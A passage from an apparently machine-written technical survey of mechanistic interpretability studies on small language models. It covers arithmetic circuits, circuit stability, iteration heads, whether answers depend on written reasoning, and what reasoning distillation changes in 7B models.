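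The two accounts are more compatible than they appear. A neuron that is active when the answer ends in 5 could be reading the period-10 circle, and one that is active for answers in the eighties could be reading the period-100 circle. Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons respond to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the model's overall representation of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also did not establish exactly how the MLPs combine the two angles, and many narrowly tuned neurons could carry out that step.

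They do conflict if the question is whether a model has one procedure that works for every sum. Researchers could run a causal test by rotating the representation of 38 by one place on the circle with period 10 and checking whether the last digit of the answer goes up by one. If this worked for nearly every number added to 38, the rotation would be a general mechanism. If it worked only for some, the collection of narrow rules would be the better description.

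Neither mechanism is multi-step reasoning. Adding two short numbers is a single operation, and a word problem may require several in the right order.

### When a small change in the sum changes the circuit

Sums of longer numbers give more direct evidence that a small model lacks a single general procedure. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, compared the attention heads that Gemma 2 2B uses for sums of different lengths. One of them, Sun (2025), developed the comparison further in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, testing all 64 combinations of digit lengths from one to eight with 1,000 sums each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for nine of these combinations.

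| Digits in first number | Second number has 2 digits | Second number has 6 digits | Second number has 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 47 | 29 |
| 6 | 70 | 67 | 7 |
| 8 | 43 | 3 | 22 |

The order of the numbers in a sum greatly affects Gemma 2 2B's accuracy. It gets 70% right when a six-digit number comes first and a two-digit number second, but 47% when the order is reversed. It is also better at adding two eight-digit numbers than at adding a six-digit number to an eight-digit one, though the shorter sum would be no harder for someone adding column by column. The model seems to do best when digits with the same place value are in matching positions in the two numbers.

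To compare circuits, Sun gives every connection in the model an importance score. If $L$ measures the model's performance, the score of connection $e$ on one kind of sum is the average change in $L$ when that connection is disabled:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\text{model without } e) - L(\text{full model})\right].$$

Ranking the connections by this score for two kinds of sum and correlating the rankings shows how similar the circuits are. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation between its subtasks stays above some chosen value $\varepsilon$, however one divides up the task:

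$$\min_{S}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon.$$

Here $S$ is one way of dividing the task, $s$ and $s'$ are two subtasks drawn from it, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation.

Sun linked kinds of sum whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, which produced roughly five groups: sums of two numbers with equal length, sums where the lengths differ by one, sums with a single-digit second number, sums with a longer first number, and sums with a longer second number. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 kinds formed one group, so the circuits for different lengths overlap. The 2024 study gives four-digit and eight-digit addition as its example of closely related sums with different circuits, but Sun's later grouping puts equal-length sums together. The difference in length between the two numbers seems to matter more than how long they are.

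A similar thing happens in Phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, when it evaluates logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the answer, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 40% and changed which connections mattered.

Circuit stability is a promising way to predict where a model will fail, but a low correlation does not prove that the method has changed, because, as Sun notes, two different sets of connections can carry out the same algorithm. The correlation also gives equal weight to about 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B, so noise in the ranking of the unimportant ones could make two circuits look more different than they are. The uneven accuracy is harder to dismiss, and it is what one would expect from a model without a general method.

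### The same task at different sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were simple, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received something. The attention heads that did a particular job could change during training or between model sizes, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. For tasks like these, even a model with 70 million parameters can have a circuit similar to that of a model 40 times larger.

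Hong and colleagues found the same four groups of heads in Gemma-2-27B as in Gemma-2-9B, but the larger model's circuit is less sequential. Some of its fact-processing heads affect the answer directly, whereas those in the 9B model work mainly through the decision heads. The 27B model also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or" in the rules.

Hong and colleagues suggest that these additions contribute to the larger model's accuracy. But they tested Gemma-2-27B on both kinds of rule and Gemma-2-9B only on "or" rules, so the smaller model didn't need to check which word the rule used. The extra heads could therefore be due to the harder task rather than the larger model. They also analyzed the 27B model less thoroughly and give sufficiency scores only for the other two models.

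The researchers also trained tiny transformers on the logic puzzles alone. One with three layers of three attention heads and no MLPs solved every test puzzle, so the task requires very few parameters. Its mechanism looked quite different from that of the released models. By the second layer, it had computed the answer for the simple rule and part of the answer for the other, and its components mixed steps that the released models keep separate. Mistral-7B is vastly larger but gets 30% of the "or" puzzles wrong, so its errors must have more to do with its training than with its size.

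The most direct comparison of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters uses an even simpler task. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Each model answered at least 98% of them correctly. The researchers swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, then patched one attention head at a time. The table shows what share of the original answer's advantage each model's two strongest heads restored.

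| Model | Strongest head | Second strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, one or two heads in the middle or later layers seem to produce most of the signal for "greater than". In Qwen2.5-3B, the same two heads were the strongest for two-, four- and eight-digit numbers, unlike the circuits for addition in Gemma 2 2B. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B spread the computation over many more heads, so models can be equally accurate but use different mechanisms.

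Their figures support this better for Gemma than for Llama. Llama's strongest head has about the same effect as Qwen2.5-7B's, with a larger gap between it and the next strongest. Llama's hidden states provide stronger evidence. When the researchers plotted these along the two directions in which they vary most, the "yes" and "no" questions were already separate by layer 13, two layers before the strongest head. In the Qwen models, the questions separated only after the layer with the strongest heads. But two directions can miss information that lies along others, so the Qwen models may also have had the answer earlier.

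The comparison also doesn't separate size from family, because the two models outside the Qwen family are the two largest. Within Qwen2.5, the strongest head matters less at 7B than at 3B, which could mean that larger models distribute the computation across more heads. Testing smaller Llama and Gemma models would help show whether size explains the difference. The task also involves little multi-step reasoning. The first digits of two random four-digit numbers differ about eight times in nine, so comparing those digits is usually enough.

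## What happens inside small models as they write out steps

A model that writes out its steps needs a different kind of circuit from one that has to answer at once. Each forward pass needs only a single lookup or calculation, but the model has to find the right earlier result among the thousands of tokens it may have read and written, and carry it to the position where it is writing. The circuit to look for therefore combines a short computation with a retrieval mechanism, and the model can reuse it at every step.

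### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, found such a mechanism in transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. One of their tasks was to say whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The model reads the digits and a marker for the end of the input, then writes a running result for each digit. If $x_t$ is the digit at position $t$ and $s_t$ is the result after that digit, each step computes

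$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad s_0 = 0.$$

For this task, $F$ gives 0 if its two inputs are equal and 1 if they differ.

The previous result is easy to find because it is always the last token in the text. To find the next digit, the model must compute how many steps it has done. The head in the first layer attends to the end marker and copies its position to the current token. The model then subtracts the marker's position from the current position and adds 1, which gives the position of the digit it needs. The head in the second layer attends to that digit and copies it, and the second MLP computes $F$. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head, although it uses two heads.

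Here is how it works on the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, with the end marker at position 5:

| Current position | Previous result | Position to read | Digit there | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (end marker) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last result is 1, which is correct because the list contains three ones.

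Interventions support this account. When the researchers forced each head to attend only to the positions specified in this account, accuracy stayed perfect. When they blocked the first head from attending to the end marker, or the second head from attending to the right digit, accuracy fell to near chance.

The retrieval mechanism also doesn't depend on what the model computes with the digits. Cabannes and colleagues trained a model to copy its input, then retrained only the second MLP on the odd-or-even task. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes over the data. In another experiment, a model that first practised a different step-by-step calculation learned the odd-or-even task in under 300 passes in total, compared with about 1,000 for a model trained on that task alone. A small model could therefore learn many kinds of step without a separate retrieval circuit for each.

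Some models solved the same tasks differently. Narrower ones sometimes attended only to every other digit, and a one-layer model learned to write correct steps without any iteration head. The tasks are also unusually regular, since each step uses the next digit in order and the previous result is always the last token. A word problem might need a number from its second sentence and a result from three steps earlier. A model could not find these by counting positions, so it would have to search by content.

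### Several sources for each written word in Llama-2 7B

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B, using puzzles about made-up creatures. A puzzle might state that Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses and tumpuses are bright, then ask whether Max is bright. Given six solved examples in the prompt, the model restates the facts in a useful order and adds the intermediate conclusion, "Max is a tumpus".

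The researchers divided each solution into ten small tasks: five choices of what to write about next, three copying tasks and two inferences. The important heads overlapped heavily across tasks, although the researchers had expected to find a separate circuit for each kind. The heads they had picked out for inference worked well on all ten tasks.

Dutta and colleagues then disabled heads by replacing each head's output with an average from other puzzles. Depending on the task, they could disable 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads, leaving 361 to 549 active, and keep at least 88% of its original accuracy. Hong and colleagues narrowed down their circuit much further, finding that 13 of Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads were enough for the logic puzzles they studied. Dutta and colleagues' method ranked heads by importance and did not search for the smallest sufficient set.

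To find where each written word came from, researchers decoded the outputs of individual attention heads with the logit lens and worked backwards through the positions those heads attended to. Several heads wrote the same answer at once but drew on different parts of the text. For "Max is a tumpus", some took "tumpus" from the puzzle and others from the sentence about lempuses that the model had just written. The two inferences relied most on the model's own text, while copying relied on the puzzle.

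A few heads took the word from the solved examples, where the same creature plays a different role, so they could promote the right word only by coincidence. Fewer heads took the word from the examples as the solution went on.

All the heads that wrote answers were in layer 16 or later of the 32-layer model. Dutta and colleagues found a related change in what the heads promote. For each token, they decoded a head's output into a single word and checked whether that word follows the token anywhere in the prompt. It rarely did for heads in the first half of the model, but it did for many in the second half. They describe this as a shift from associations learned in training to the content of the prompt.

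The model already uses the prompt before layer 16, however. Dutta and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's hidden states for two creatures, and it could tell whether the puzzle linked them, most accurately at around layers 10 to 15. The early layers must therefore be combining facts from the puzzle. The logit lens also works poorly in early layers, so part of the apparent shift may come from the lens itself. The safest reading is that the first half of the model gathers information from the prompt and the second half turns it into the next word.

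### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

If Llama-2 7B can take "tumpus" from either the puzzle or its own text, it may not have relied on the sentence it wrote. Pan and colleagues cite studies in which models reached correct answers even when the solved examples in the prompt contained invalid reasoning, as long as the examples had a coherent structure. We therefore can't establish how a model reached its answer just by reading its solution.

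Changing a step after a model has written it directly tests whether the model uses that step. Suppose a model has written "6 + 4 = 10" and must now add 7. If someone changes the 10 to 11, a model that uses the written result should write 18, while one that goes back to the original numbers should still write 17. Dutta and colleagues traced their pathways from attention and decoded outputs but did not change the written steps in this way, so they can't say how much each source contributed.

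*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests three models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Each writes a long stretch of reasoning and then a self-contained answer. On MATH-500, the reasoning improved accuracy by about 10% in these models and about 5% in the full R1. To suppress the reasoning, the researchers began it with a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking. But they still asked for step-by-step work, so the answer itself could contain a solution. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of the extra reasoning, which is less than the full benefit of writing steps.

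In all three models, some heads in the middle layers attended to the start of the reasoning when the model began its answer, then moved forward through the reasoning as the model wrote. When the reasoning contained two solutions, a head sometimes followed both in parallel. The heads that followed the reasoning overlapped little with those that the same tests identified as general copying heads.

Such heads might help explain a mistake by the 1.5B model, which had to simplify an expression to the form $Ar^2 + Br + C$. The right answer was $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the model wrote that $C$ is 0 instead of $-24$. As it wrote this, one of the heads attended strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is 0. The model may have confused the zero $r^3$ term with the constant. The researchers did not confirm this, which would require blocking that head from attending to the remark and checking whether the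 model then gave $-24$.

Zhang and colleagues did intervene on a simpler task. One question asked whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and its partner asked the same about a hexagon. In one model, they copied the hidden state at the number in the reasoning for one question into the reasoning for the other. This moved the final answer up to about halfway toward the other number. A full flip would be close to 1 on their scale, though they describe these smaller changes as flipping the answer.

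The patch worked at the reasoning token in early layers and at the end of the answer in later ones. The switch happened in the middle layers, roughly where the heads that follow the reasoning are. The final answer therefore depends partly on the reasoning, even in a small model. But the number the researchers changed was already the conclusion, so the experiment does not show whether that conclusion depended on the steps before it. The effect was also stronger when the reasoning stated the number in the same format as the answer, so simple copying may explain much of it. The researchers did not trace a circuit.

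### What reasoning training changes in a 7B model

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines what reasoning training changes inside a small model. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same model after distillation from R1.

Hu and colleagues trained transcoders to imitate only the difference that distillation made to the MLPs. In each layer, the adapter $T$ satisfies

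$$\text{MLP}_{\text{before}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{after}}(x).$$

Each of the model's 28 layers has an adapter with 8,192 features, for a total of about 229,000. The rest of the model, including its attention heads, comes from the distilled version.

To find out how much those other parts contribute, the researchers also built a hybrid that combines them with the original MLPs and has no adapters. It showed little sign of reasoning and wrote answers about as short as the original model's. The table shows how often each version's top choice for the next token differed from the distilled model's.

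| Version | Different top choice |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without adapters | 28.5% |
| With adapters, 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| With adapters, 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |

An average of 0.1 active features per layer is only about three features per token across the whole model. With so few active, the adapters removed more than half of the hybrid's disagreement. They also reproduced the distilled model's long responses and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its accuracy gains on mathematics and science tests.

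So the change in the MLPs is necessary for this model's reasoning, and a few features at a time can describe most of that change. The MLP change may not be sufficient, because every version with adapters also had the distilled model's attention heads. Combining the adapters with the original heads would show whether the changes to attention matter too, but Hu and colleagues did not report a version that did this.

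They next asked a language model to sort 7,000 of the features by the text that activates them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, such as those for punctuation, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% related directly to reasoning behaviour, such as returning to an earlier assumption. The researchers suggest that distillation may have added more subject knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. They acknowledge that the sorting is a rough measure. A feature that responds to equations might help the model choose its next step but would still count as technical content.

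### Features that make a model write "wait"

Hu and colleagues tested the effects of features that promote the word "wait" in reasoning models. These models often write "wait" and then reconsider, which looks like a response to a possible mistake, so a researcher might easily label such features as ones for checking or doubt.

In one problem from the 2025 AIME, the model had correctly found the two number bases, 21 and 49, and their sum, 70. Its most likely next word was "Wait". An attribution graph of the adapter features traced this mainly to features that promote hesitation words. Those features received input from others that respond only to the fixed formatting at the start of the prompt. The graph contained no adapter features for checking the result or for uncertainty, and the token "70" contributed very little.

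Hu and colleagues identified 4,812 features that promote hesitation and 811 that respond to the formatting, together about 2.4% of the total. Removing both groups had these effects:

| Measure | All features | Both groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Average response length in tokens | 7,800 | 3,500 |
| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | 26% | 20% |

Accuracy did not change on MATH500, AMC23 (an easier mathematics competition) or GPQA Diamond. The hybrid almost never wrote "wait", but adding both groups of features made it write the word 8.2 times per 1,000 tokens. Adding either group alone, or tens of thousands of random features, had a much smaller effect. Suppressing the hesitation features in the distilled model also shortened its responses and slightly lowered its accuracy.

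These features clearly control a behaviour, but that behaviour is mostly using certain words and writing for longer. On three of the four tests, the model solved as many problems without them. The fall on AIME 2025 was about two of the 30 problems. It could be chance, or hesitation might help only when problems are hard enough for the first attempt to go wrong.

The original model may still contribute to the decision to backtrack, or reconsider earlier steps. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They found a direction (a pattern of values that can be stronger or weaker) in the original model's hidden states. Adding it to the distilled model's hidden states made that model backtrack, but adding it to the original model's did not. The representation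 therefore existed before reasoning training connected it to backtracking.

Ward and colleagues report that simple properties of individual tokens do not explain the effect. The direction might represent something like doubt, or it might only mark points in a text where a change of course is common. Hu and colleagues' graphs can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they represent everything the original model computes as a plain connection between the new features. The graphs do show that the hesitation features get most of their input from the original model, as Ward and colleagues' account would predict.

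*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) extends this idea. It sorts reasoning into categories, constructs a direction for each category in models without reasoning training, and uses these directions to steer the models. It proposes that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. The success of training just 13 parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also suggests this.

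### Attention heads that appear during training

Hu and colleagues' adapters cover only the MLPs. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied attention heads. They used edge attribution patching to find a circuit before and after reasoning training, and called a head "emergent" if it appeared only in the later circuit. To test whether these heads matter, they set the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero. For comparison, they also disabled heads found only in the original model's circuit and heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The table gives the resulting scores for two distilled R1 models.

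| Model | Heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Original model only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | Trivia | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Original model only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
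| 7B | Trivia | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Disabling the emergent heads lowered the 1.5B model's scores but raised three of the 7B model's four, although Park and colleagues write that it consistently lowers performance. In the 1.5B model, two of the four scores fell further when the researchers disabled heads from the original model's circuit, and disabling the trivia heads reduced every score to zero. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so some of these differences are probably noise. The results give little reason to regard the emergent heads as specialised for reasoning.

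The method for finding the circuits may be part of the problem. The researchers compared the opening of a reasoning model's response, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the original model's more formal opening. Heads that distinguish the two could be responding to writing style rather than to any step in a solution.

Their comparison of two ways to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more informative. When the model learned to imitate written solutions, many new heads entered its circuit, about half of them within the first 100 training steps, and most stayed. Disabling about ten of these heads cut scores sharply, often to nearly zero. Under reinforcement learning, far fewer heads entered, and they joined and left the circuit as the model's success rate rose and fell.

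But a head counts as part of the circuit only if its connections rank high enough, so some heads may have entered and left the circuit because they were close to the cutoff. Changing the strength of heads had mixed effects. Halving the output of one group of heads that appeared during reinforcement learning lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 13.3 to 3.3 but raised the score on MATH from 56 to 63.

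### Tracing an answer back through a whole solution

Each of these studies explains part of a written solution, such as one step, the last conclusion or the word "wait". *GraphGhost*, by Dai, Long and colleagues (2025), tries to connect all the steps. The method starts from the final answer and uses transcoders to find which earlier tokens contributed to it. It then does the same for each of those tokens that the model wrote, until only tokens from the question remain. This produces a graph of which tokens led to which. Tracing one solution takes between half an hour and three hours on an H200 processor.

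In an example from Qwen3-0.6B, the graph links the answer, 14, to numbers earlier in the solution, including 30 and 28, which the model copied from the question. Some links have little to do with arithmetic. Each step number is linked to the next, and the "1" in 14 depends partly on the equals sign before it.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the graphs contain the tokens that matter by giving models only the tokens in the graphs and comparing their answers with the original ones. The models kept their original answers more often with these tokens than with tokens chosen by attention or at random. This supports the selection of tokens, but not the individual links between them.

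They also combined the graphs from many problems and disabled the most influential tokens at particular layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, disabling one of the top ten changed the answer in 58% of cases on average, compared with 28% in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling the space character at layer 27 had the strongest effect in Qwen3-0.6B, changing 97% of answers. Spaces occur throughout a solution, so setting their hidden states to zero could disrupt almost anything the model does. In another case, disabling the full stop at layer 25 corrected a wrong answer. The model had counted scissors as crayons and got 19, but with the full stop disabled it wrote a different solution and got 17. The full stop evidently affects what the model writes next, but this doesn't show that it is a step in the reasoning.

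None of the studies described here traces a complete multi-step solution in a small model and confirms each link by intervention. *GraphGhost* comes closest because it follows an answer back to the question, but it doesn't test whether each written result determines the next. To test this, researchers could change the intermediate numbers in a solution one at a time, check that every later number changes as the graph predicts, and then disable the heads that carry each number forward. If the model returned to its original answer despite the changed numbers, it would be relying on a route that the written solution doesn't show.
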